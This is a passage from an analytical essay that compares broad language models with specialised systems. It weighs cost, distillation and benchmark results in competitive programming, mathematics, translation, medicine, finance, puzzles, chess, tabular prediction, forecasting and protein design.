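In the earlier example, the narrow model had a billion parameters and trained on a billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. Training the broad model's 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of all kinds would take about 6 × 10^23, or 100,000 times as many. If 100,000 groups of users shared the broad model, each group's share of the training operations would equal what its own specialist would need. But the broad model would still take 100 times as many operations to process each token.

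If a company can already rent the broad model, training a narrow one would save computation overall only after about 30 million tokens, or 60,000 queries of 500 tokens each. A busy customer-service department could reach that in weeks. But this leaves out the cost of engineers, data collection, and the narrow model's extra mistakes, which may be far more expensive than the computation. A provider with many customers can also keep its chips busy all day, while the chips running a company's private model may sit idle at night.

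Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap because they use only some of their parameters for each token. They save less memory than computation. Ablin and colleagues point out that all the experts have to be available, because the model chooses among them only after the input arrives.

*Distillation* is another way to cut running costs. A developer runs a large model, the teacher, on many inputs and trains a small model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The student often learns more from these outputs than it would from the original data. If the next word in a text is "doctor", the original data show only that word, but the teacher's output may also show that "nurse" was likely and "bicycle" was not. The teacher can also label new examples when human labels are scarce. Google used distillation to train the smaller versions of its Gemma 2 language models.

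The teacher in distillation doesn't have to be broad: Stockfish's network and SimpleFold both learned mostly from the outputs of other narrow systems. When the teacher is a broad language model, it is harder to say which kind of system has won. A small, narrow model that only sorts insurance claims may replace the large model in daily use. But much of its skill comes from transfer that happened inside the large model, and its makers may need that model again when the claims change.

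Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA applied this reasoning to agents in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). An agent may call a language model hundreds of times during one job, and many of the calls are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date or formatting a command. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. It recommends recording an agent's calls, grouping those that recur, and fine-tuning a small model for each group, while keeping a large model for open-ended reasoning and conversation.

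This argument is about which model people should use, not which is more capable. A small model can be the right choice for extracting dates even if a large one makes slightly fewer mistakes. Conversely, a company may use a broad model for a task that a specialist would do better, because it already has the broad model and the task isn't worth a month of an engineer's time. Market share is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability, and test scores only weakly predict which model people will use.

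As computation gets cheaper, broad models could take over many small jobs from narrow ones without getting better at them. If processing a document costs ten cents with a broad model and a tenth of a cent with a narrow one, a company with a million documents saves $99,000 by using the narrow one. If both prices fall a hundredfold, it saves $990 and may not bother to build the narrow model. The saving stays large only where use grows as fast as prices fall, as it may for agents that call a model millions of times.

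## Tasks where broad models overtook specialised systems

In several fields, broad models have replaced specialised systems because they perform better, not just because they are cheaper to adopt. The best evidence that the bitter lesson favours general models comes from competitive programming, mathematics, translation, medicine, finance and abstract puzzles. But the winning model usually had far more computation than its rival, and its developers had often trained it heavily on the same kind of task. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the model won because it was broad.

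### Competitive programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students. The 2024 contest had six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem and earn partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem, called subtasks.

OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with o1-ioi, a specialised version of its reasoning model o1. (A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.) OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the company gave o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and then wrote a procedure for choosing what to submit. The model generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, along with 256 test inputs. The procedure grouped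 programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests, and submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI later tried its next general model, o3, on the same problems with almost no hand-written strategy. The researchers gave o3 each whole problem, collected 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and comparing their answers.

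| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362, so it had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure for choosing which ones to submit had missed them.

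o3's result is strong evidence that learned strategies can replace hand-written ones, as the methods reading predicts. It is weaker evidence that broad models outperform specialised ones, because o1-ioi was a broad model with some extra training. o3 had also received more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not report how much of it used programming problems. The version of o3 that attempted the IOI problems also had more recent training data. Some of the improvement extended beyond contests, since o3 scored about 23 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

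Researchers soon returned to hand-written strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025) achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, by grouping and ranking its programs much as OpenAI had done. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained further in several domains, but its developers still used an IOI-specific procedure with up to 50 rounds of 40 candidate programs for each subtask.

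The best result came from a specialised system. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's general Nemotron models on worked solutions that stronger general models had written for contest problems. They also designed a search called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, GenCorrect submits ten that differ from one another, and the scores and best attempts go into the next round. For the smaller of their two models, they measured what each step added on the 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438 points.

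| Stage | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| General starting model, one attempt | 130 |
| After fine-tuning on 1.2 million worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning on programming problems | 291 |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 |

The larger model attempted the 2026 problems during the contest, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, though the organisers did not supervise the run. It scored 535 out of 600, and the best human scored 498. It also had up to 760 graphics chips, which no contestant had.

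A general model still did better on single attempts. GLM-5.2, which wrote the training examples for the 2026 entry, scored 66% on the 2025 problems, while the specialised model trained on those examples scored 59%. Ficek and colleagues applied GenCorrect to their own models, not to GLM-5.2, so the 2026 win may be due more to the search than to the specialised training. Specialisation clearly saved computation. The smaller model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, but after its extra training it scored higher on single attempts than its larger general competitor, which uses 55 billion.

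### Mathematics

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, could prove theorems only in plane geometry. A small language model, trained from scratch on about 100 million artificial examples, suggested points to add to a diagram, and a hand-written program deduced what followed. Together they solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, while the previous best program had solved ten.

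That July, DeepMind tested an improved AlphaGeometry alongside AlphaProof, which covered other branches of mathematics. AlphaProof used a version of AlphaZero's training method to search for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The pair solved four of that year's six olympiad problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system spent up to three days on a single problem, while human contestants have nine hours for all six.

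In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. Each was a single model, whereas Google DeepMind's 2024 entry had combined two specialised systems and needed people to translate the problems into formal language.

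The two laboratories described their models as general, but they gave different accounts of the training. DeepMind's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, was a broad model with targeted training. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data and had given it a curated set of good solutions and some general hints for olympiad problems. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, wrote that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology" and credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was olympiad mathematics.

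Harmonic's specialised prover, Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. At the olympiad, broad models therefore overtook the specialised systems of 2024 but only matched those of 2025. Even Aristotle relied on a large language model that Harmonic had trained to write formal proofs.

Breadth may matter more in research, where a mathematician has to read earlier work, choose which intermediate results to attempt, run numerical experiments and recognise when an approach has failed. OpenAI's agents, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, had to do much more than search for a proof of a statement someone else had prepared. Their solution is the most impressive result for broad models in mathematics, but it is a poor test of breadth because OpenAI used so much computation. It would be fairer to compare the agents with a specialised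 prover given as much computation than with AlphaProof in 2024.

### Translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition for translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems. Professional translators marked errors and gave scores in 16 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, came first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of them.

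The table shows some of the average scores, out of 100, that human evaluators gave to translations from English. Algharb (14 billion parameters) and Shy-hunyuan-MT (7 billion) are language models that their developers tuned for translation. Online-B is a commercial translation service that the organisers kept anonymous.

| Into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Online-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
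| Chinese | 83.8 | 88.4 | 88.2 | Not judged |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 90.0 | 88.4 | Not judged |
| Russian | 83.4 | 73.3 | 80.2 | Not judged |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 91.1 | 1.7 | 67.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The small specialised models beat Gemini in Chinese and stayed close in Ukrainian, but were much less reliable across languages. They scored very low in Egyptian Arabic, possibly because they wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect. GPT-4.1, another general model, scored 77.0 there. The commercial service scored far below Gemini in the three languages here for which people judged it, though it ranked third or fourth in Serbian.

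The competition did not hold computation equal across systems. Gemini reasoned before translating, and its translations of the main test set cost about $251, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1's. Most of the systems that lost were themselves broad models that had been specialised. Almost every team used a language model, most commonly by fine-tuning one. Algharb's developers, for example, started with Qwen 3, a general model from Alibaba.

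Human judgement changed the ranking considerably. Automatic scoring had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but it did worse when people judged it. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this is because its developers had used similar automatic scores as rewards in training.

More recent automatic comparisons are hard to interpret. TranslateGemma is a general model that Google retrained for translation. *In the Blind* (2026) compares it with other models on the 2026 competition's texts using MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower scores are better. TranslateGemma averaged 4.4, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.2 and Gemini 5.0 when they received only the organisers' instructions. But Google had used a version of MetricX as a reward when training TranslateGemma. In one case, MetricX also gave a fluent Russian text a better score than a correct Kazakh one, although the task was to translate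 into Kazakh.

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) gives a more useful comparison because it separates models that answer immediately from models that reason first. Its specialised model answers immediately and uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The table gives average scores out of 100 on two automatic measures, Tencent's own and an older one called GEMBA.

| System | Reasons first? | Tencent's measure | GEMBA |
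|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 (specialised) | No | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Microsoft Translator (specialised) | No | 71.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (general) | No | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (general) | No | 84.3 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (general) | Yes | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (general) | Yes | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general) | Yes | 91.8 | 83.3 |

Hy-MT3 scored slightly higher than every general model that answered without reasoning first, including much larger ones. The best general models passed it only when they reasoned. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's score by almost ten points without changing how many subjects it covered, so much of the broad models' lead seems to come from extra computation when answering. This probably overstates the gain, since DeepSeek's own model was one of the two judges behind Tencent's measure. On GEMBA, which uses a different judge, reasoning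 added less than four points.

A narrow model could in principle learn to reason too. But developers have mostly taught models to reason using mathematics and programming, so a translation model that can reason is benefiting from training outside translation.

The University of Amsterdam's entries in the WMT translation task show how practice has changed. Its 2025 entry was a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for translation, but in 2026 the group trained no model. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote eight successive drafts of every translation. Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose the best draft by comparing them in pairs, making 142 comparisons for each text.

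The group chose a general model as the judge because it did better than specialised quality-scoring models. On English texts translated into Russian, they measured how closely each judge's ranking of eight translations matched a human ranking, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 100 perfect agreement. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 30.6 and the best specialised scorer 8.6. Part of this gap may have the same cause as Shy-hunyuan-MT's misleading lead. Developers had used specialised scorers to train some of the 2025 systems or to choose their outputs, and a scorer is a poor judge of translations that were already optimised for its scores.

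### Medicine and finance

In 2022, Karan Singhal and colleagues adapted a language model to medicine. The resulting model, Google's Med-PaLM, was the first system to pass MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Over the next two years, the top score alternated between specialised and general models.

| System | Year | Kind | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
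| Med-PaLM | 2022 | Specialised | 67% |
| GPT-4, with five worked examples | 2023 | General | 81% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023 | Specialised | 86.5% |
| GPT-4, with Medprompt | 2023 | General | 90.2% |
| Med-Gemini | 2024 | Specialised | 91.1% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | General | 96% |

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft designed Medprompt to get better answers from GPT-4 without retraining it. For each question, Medprompt found similar questions with known answers, added reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them, asked the new question several times with the answer options in a different order each time, and chose the most common answer. When o1-preview appeared a year later, Nori's team found that it did better without Medprompt than GPT-4 had done with it, and that adding worked examples made o1-preview slightly worse.

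The table suggests that both medical training and general progress helped. Google improved each of its general models by adapting it to medicine, but OpenAI's next general model brought a larger gain than the adaptation had. OpenAI has not published o1-preview's training data, which may have included a lot of medical material. Multiple-choice exams are a limited test of what doctors do, and scores close to 100% make it hard to tell the best systems apart.

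In 2025 Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared two specialised tools that doctors already used, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 1,000 test items, some from MedQA and some that graded replies to health questions. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best. This is a comparison between products, since the specialised tools also use language models, which may be smaller or older. The makers of the specialised tools also designed them to find and cite medical literature, which exam questions do not test.

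The best-known case in finance is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch and described in March 2023. About half of its training text came from finance. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with GPT-4's. On ConvFinQA, which asks a series of questions about the figures in company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements, but a much older kind of model, trained only for that task, easily beat both.

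BloombergGPT, which people often cite as proof that specialised language models are a waste of money, was trained with far less compute than GPT-4. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so BloombergGPT's 50 billion parameters and 569 billion tokens required about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25, more than 100 times as many.

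Bloomberg's own paper has a fairer comparison, between BloombergGPT and BLOOM, a general model released in 2022. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as BloombergGPT. It still answered only 36% of the ConvFinQA questions correctly, and its average across Bloomberg's other financial tests was also lower than BloombergGPT's. Financial training therefore helped when budgets were similar. GPT-4 won because OpenAI could spend far more, which fits the argument about shared costs better than any argument about transfer.

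### Abstract puzzles

In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, a network for such puzzles with only seven million parameters. It holds a draft answer and an array of working numbers. Its two layers update the working numbers several times, then use them to revise the draft, and the model repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Because it reuses the same parameters at every step, this small network can perform as many successive computations as a much deeper one.

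Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the model only on puzzles of this kind, including the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the benchmark and 8% in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37% and 5%. DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model with almost 100,000 times as many parameters as Jolicoeur-Martineau's, solved 16% and 1%. Models trained separately with the same method could also solve difficult sudoku puzzles and mazes, so the method, like MuZero's, was fairly general but produced narrow models.

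Specialised systems did not keep their lead over general models on ARC-AGI-2. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had solved 85% of the puzzles. Since Chollet meant them to be unfamiliar, this looks like good evidence that a broad model can handle something new.

However, laboratories had reasons to prepare their models for such a famous test. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, the version it tested had trained on about three quarters of the public training puzzles for the first benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later noticed that a Gemini 3 model's reasoning correctly used the puzzles' code for matching digits to colours. The prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither colours nor the benchmark's name, so the model had almost certainly met similar puzzles in training. Training on similar puzzles is legitimate, and the Tiny Recursive Model did it too,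 but it means that Gemini's score does not purely measure general ability.

The best choice of model also depended on the computing budget. ARC Prize's 2025 competition gave every entrant the same small budget, which excluded the largest models. A team from NVIDIA won with a language model of four billion parameters that it had specialised for the task by training it on a large number of artificial puzzles. The model solved 24% of the competition's hidden puzzles, although an expensive general model could soon solve far more.

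### Targeted training inside broad models

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that this kind of preparation is now a normal part of making language models. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he writes that improving a model's knowledge is "a more piecemeal process than is widely appreciated". Training on the public web taught models about many subjects at once, but further progress took more work after laboratories had used most of that text. To make a model better at one programming language or one area of healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

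A broad model that beats a medical specialist may therefore have had as much medical training as the specialist. To isolate the effect of breadth, a laboratory would have to train a specialist with the same budget as its broad model, using only the domain data from that model's training set. Of these comparisons, only the one between BloombergGPT and BLOOM had similar budgets. BloombergGPT, which had more domain data, did better, though about half its training text came from outside finance. Laboratories have little reason to run the full experiment, because the specialist would cost as much as the broad model and have far fewer customers.

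Targeted training doesn't count against the models reading as a forecast that broad models will win. If a laboratory can add olympiad proofs, contest programming and web browsing to one set of parameters without making the model worse at other things, that model can replace several specialised ones, whether or not the skills help each other. Combining the skills is an achievement, because training on one task often makes a model worse at another. But broad models would then win because more computation lets laboratories put more specialised training into a single model, not because it makes that training unnecessary.

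On this account, how quickly broad models take over a task depends partly on how easily a laboratory can create practice problems for it. Programming and mathematics were early successes partly because a computer can check a program or a formal proof in seconds, so a model can attempt millions of problems without a person grading them. Ng expects such piecemeal improvements to keep progress rapid. These improvements should come more slowly for tasks whose results take months to check or that only a few hundred people need, because a laboratory would do similar work for much less benefit.

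## Tasks where specialised learned systems still lead

Language models that play chess from their own parameters almost certainly remain far weaker than chess engines, even though a computer can generate any number of practice games. This suggests that broad models don't always take over tasks fastest where laboratories can easily create practice problems. Specialised systems also lead at predicting from tables, forecasting from numbers alone and working out the shapes of proteins. General models have started to catch up in protein design.

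### Chess

In August 2025, Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight general language models, none of which could use a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200 Elo and Grok 4's at about 800, the level of casual players. Kimi K2 lost its match because it repeatedly attempted illegal moves.

Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are rated around 3,600 on the lists that enthusiasts compile from games between engines. Carlsen's highest official rating is 2,882. These ratings come from separate pools of players, so comparisons between them are approximate. The reasoning models of late 2026 are much more capable than o3 and probably play better chess, but o3 was more than 2,000 points behind the engines. If we take the ratings at face value, even a model as good as Carlsen at his peak would score less than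 2% against Stockfish on average.

The engines also need far less computation. Stockfish examines something like a million positions a second on one processor core. If each position costs 100,000 operations, which is a rough guess, that makes 10^11 operations a second. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs twice that for a single token. If it reasons for 5,000 tokens before moving, it uses about 10^15 operations, or 10,000 times as many as Stockfish uses in a second. (Leela has a much larger network than Stockfish and examines far fewer positions, usually on a graphics chip.)

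The design used for language models can produce strong chess players, so it is not what holds language models back. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without any search. It received each position as a short string of characters and learned to predict the score the chess engine Stockfish would give each possible move. After training on about 15 billion such scores, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher than official ones. Another DeepMind team trained a single language model on written records of chess and three other board games, and it played chess at grandmaster level when it could search a small number of moves.

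General language models could presumably learn to play this well if a laboratory put enough chess into their training. At about 80 tokens per scored move, Ruoss's data come to 1.2 trillion tokens. That is a noticeable share of even a very large training set, and including it might interfere with other skills. The resulting model would still lose to Stockfish, which is free to download. As Goldfeder and colleagues remark, writing a program that plays much better than Carlsen is no longer very hard, so a model that can write software could win at chess more easily by writing such a program than by learning to play.

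### Prediction from tables

Hospitals and businesses keep much of their data in tables, and no free program makes perfect predictions from it. The simplest way to get a prediction from a language model is to write each row as text, such as "age 61, blood pressure 150, smoker", and ask for the missing entry.

Using a language model this way works best when there are only a few examples with known answers. The model's training text already describes smoking and high blood pressure as dangerous, whereas a program given only numbers has to learn that from the examples. With more examples, Rezaee reports, gradient-boosted trees overtake language models at a much lower cost. Gradient-boosted trees are collections of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. TabPFN, the network trained on artificial prediction problems, beats boosted trees on small tables.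 It also matches software that automatically tries and tunes many kinds of model, and is about 230 times faster.

One apparent success for language models was Tabula-8B, which its developers trained further on tables. They reported that it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than TabPFN and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. Later researchers trained Tabula-8B's base model to follow instructions, without giving it any tables, and it reached 92% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. They also found test data in Tabula-8B's training set that the usual duplicate checks had missed.

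The general model did almost as well as one with special training, but its score may partly reflect memory rather than the benefits of breadth, because language models have often seen the test tables before. Other researchers found such contamination in four of eight widely used collections, and language models did poorly on statistical problems that they could solve only from the examples provided.

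Across 142 datasets, TabPFN and its successors did best on small and medium tables whose new rows resembled the training rows. When the new rows came from a later period or a different group, boosted trees and other neural networks were often as good or better.

TabPFN supports, on a smaller scale, the view that the bitter lesson favours general models, since one network now does much of what used to require a separate model for each table. But its breadth comes from numerical problems rather than language, and so far that kind of breadth has been more useful for tables.

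### Forecasting

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the electricity a city uses each hour. Around 2023, several groups tried to forecast time series with existing language models, hoping that models trained to continue text would also be good at continuing other sequences. They cut each series into short pieces, converted each piece into the kind of array the model processes internally, passed these arrays through the model, and converted the output into a forecast.

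Mingtian Tan and colleagues tested in 2024 whether language models improve time-series forecasting. They took three well-known forecasting systems, Time-LLM, OneFitsAll and CALF, and trained versions with the language model either removed or replaced by a single small layer. They compared accuracy on 13 datasets using two error measures, making 26 comparisons for each system. The simplified versions beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19, and needed up to a thousand times less computing time.

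Two further experiments showed why. Tan's team replaced the language model's parameters with random numbers and retrained the system, and it forecast about as well as before, so pretraining on billions of words had contributed little. The forecasts also barely changed when the team shuffled the input measurements, whereas a system that had learned how a series develops over time should have done much worse.

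This is strong evidence against reusing a language model's parameters for a different kind of data. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the three systems used GPT-2, from 2019, and a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. The forecasts also didn't depend on written information, and nobody prompted a language model to forecast by reasoning about the figures.

Most of the leading forecasting models since then have been trained only on numbers. Amazon's Chronos is designed like a language model, but its vocabulary consists of rounded measurements instead of words. TiRex, from 2025, contains no language model, and it had the best results on GIFT-Eval, a large forecasting benchmark, when it appeared. Both can forecast series from fields that were not in their training data. As with TabPFN, one model trained on many subjects has replaced many small ones, but only within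 a single kind of data.

Language models do have an advantage when the numbers leave out something important. In 2024, Andrew Williams and colleagues built 71 forecasting tasks that included a written description of relevant circumstances, such as an event that would disrupt the usual pattern. Large language models given both the figures and the text did better than forecasting systems that could use only the figures. A broad model may therefore be the better choice for forecasting sales at a shop that is about to close for repairs, while a specialised one may be better for forecasting demand on a power grid on an ordinary day. Chronicle, a newer system, learns from text and time series together from the start and might combine the two advantages, but it is still small and nobody has replicated its results.

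### A review of nine kinds of data

Rezaee reviewed 186 papers from 2016 to 2026 to examine whether these cases are part of a wider pattern. The papers cover tables, graphs, time series, vision, chemistry, computer code, knowledge graphs, point clouds and proteins. For each kind of data, Rezaee identified the structure that specialised networks exploit, looked for the best results from language models, and checked how much of those results remained under tighter controls.

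A graph is a set of points with links between them, such as people and their friendships. The order in which the friendships are listed doesn't matter, and specialised graph networks give the same answer for every order. A language model can explain this rule and still break it when computing with a graph. When researchers in a 2023 study changed only how they wrote a graph as text, the same model's accuracy varied by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

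Rezaee found no kind of data for which language models had generally replaced specialised designs. Where they seemed to match or beat a specialised system, there was often another explanation. For example, language models outperformed older methods at filling gaps in knowledge graphs (databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France"), but only the language models had received written descriptions of each entry. Researchers also repeatedly added specialised parts back. For tables, as in the protein and chemistry work, one group kept a language model to interpret the words but added a separate component to handle the relations between entries.

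The last finding is weaker than it looks. Chung complained that researchers publish papers by adding things to models, so they would probably keep adding specialised parts even if larger models didn't need them. Many of the studies also used language models that are now several generations old. Rezaee, the only author, screened all the papers alone, and in a check his decisions agreed only moderately with an independent rater's (0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

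A more basic problem is that Rezaee sets a very demanding standard for replacement. He argues that matching a specialist's outputs can never show that a model has replaced it, because the model might reach the same answers in a different way. He also doesn't count it as replacement when a language model orchestrates a computation by writing a program. These distinctions matter for understanding how the models work, but people stop using a specialised system when something else does the job. A broad model could do that by writing its own program for each new problem, as with OpenAI's protein designs.

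### Protein design

A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen spot on another protein, called the target. Many modern drugs work this way. Designers of small binders usually use three specialised networks in sequence. A generator such as RFdiffusion produces a three-dimensional shape that should fit against the target. A second network picks a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor then estimates whether the protein would attach, and the designers make only the most promising candidates in a laboratory.

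OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reported that general models could do part of this work by reasoning and writing code. Given the structures of five human proteins, GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small binders. In one example, it suggested how the binder and its target might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would support that interaction. Specialised networks handled the remaining steps: according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 filtered the candidates.

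OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding.

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

GPT-6.2 therefore succeeded at least once with every target, but more than half of its successes came from a single target. The specialised networks also selected which designs to test, so the 10.9% is partly due to them.

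Specialised generators have done better. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a 19% success rate in 2023, as noted in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). A closer comparison is AlphaProteo, which DeepMind described in 2024. It produced binders for all five of OpenAI's targets, and roughly 9% to 33% of its designs worked, depending on the target. All five targets have since become standard tests for binder design, as in *SeedProteo* (2025), so GPT-6.2 may have been exposed to reports of successful binders for them.

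These rates depend heavily on the target. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports that 63.5% of the designs from its specialised generator bound the protein PDGFR. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), a language-model agent gave a specialised generator written instructions for designing binders to GM2A, a protein for which nobody had reported a newly designed binder. Only six of the 89 designs that the laboratory could test (7%) bound reasonably tightly. That could still be a greater achievement than 60% on an easy target.

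Binding to the target is only the first requirement, and OpenAI published no figures for how tightly its proteins bound. The usual measure is the dissociation constant, roughly the concentration of target at which half the binders are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. *TorchCraft* (2026), which describes another specialised tool, reports constants of 8.6 nanomolar for a binder to IL-7Rα and 23.3 nanomolar for a binder to PD-L1. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports a constant below one nanomolar for PD-L1 after testing 35 designs.

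GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. The proteins bound MDM2 in 85% of cases and VEGF-A in 62%. This task is easier because the shape already fits, but the results suggest that general models might soon be able to choose amino acids for their own shapes too.

General models seem much further from being able to pick the best candidates. That step relies on predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. OpenAI's best internal model averaged a TM-score of 0.38 on this task, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2. Unrelated proteins typically score below 0.3, so the general model's predictions were not much better than guesses.

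OpenAI's models did better in its other computer tests. In one, a model had to build a protein around a fixed fragment. OpenAI's internal model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts and RFdiffusion in 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In another, GPT-6.2 placed small molecules correctly against proteins 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. But RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, so these results don't show that general models have passed the best specialised tools. OpenAI also warns that its models may have memorised some of the test structures, which were public.

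### Broad models that run specialised tools

Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried a different division of labour, in which Claude planned the work and open-source specialised networks designed the binders (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*). People chose the targets and paid for the computers. Claude read about each target, decided where a binder should attach, installed the software, ran it for one or two days, and returned 30 ranked designs. Laboratories tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets, and 354 of the designs (27%) bound. For all but one target, at least one design worked.

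This is more than double OpenAI's rate and above the 10% to 15% that Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives as typical for the field. On RBX1, a protein that had recently been the subject of an open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. More computation seemed to help. When one of the two Claude models worked on a single target at a time, with almost three times the budget per target, its success rate rose from 27% to 35%.

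Claude also had a lot of human help in advance. Its instructions ran to about 16,000 words, a third of which was scientific advice, including which tools to consider, how to filter designs and which scores to trust. Joe Horsman, who writes about AI and biology, thinks perhaps a couple of thousand people could have written them. He argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) that Claude had learned to run the programs experts already use, rather than learning protein physics. He expects this arrangement to last, because biology is too varied for one model and specialised tools can use private data. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's designs, also describes a future in which general models plan and specialised models design.

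OpenAI's results are a partial counterexample to Horsman's forecast, since GPT-6.2 did the work of one specialised tool by itself, though less well than the specialised tools do. An agent like Claude could use both approaches, taking a general model's proposals for some targets and RFdiffusion's for others. It would have a reason to drop the specialised tools only if they stopped adding anything.

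### Why specialised systems are ahead

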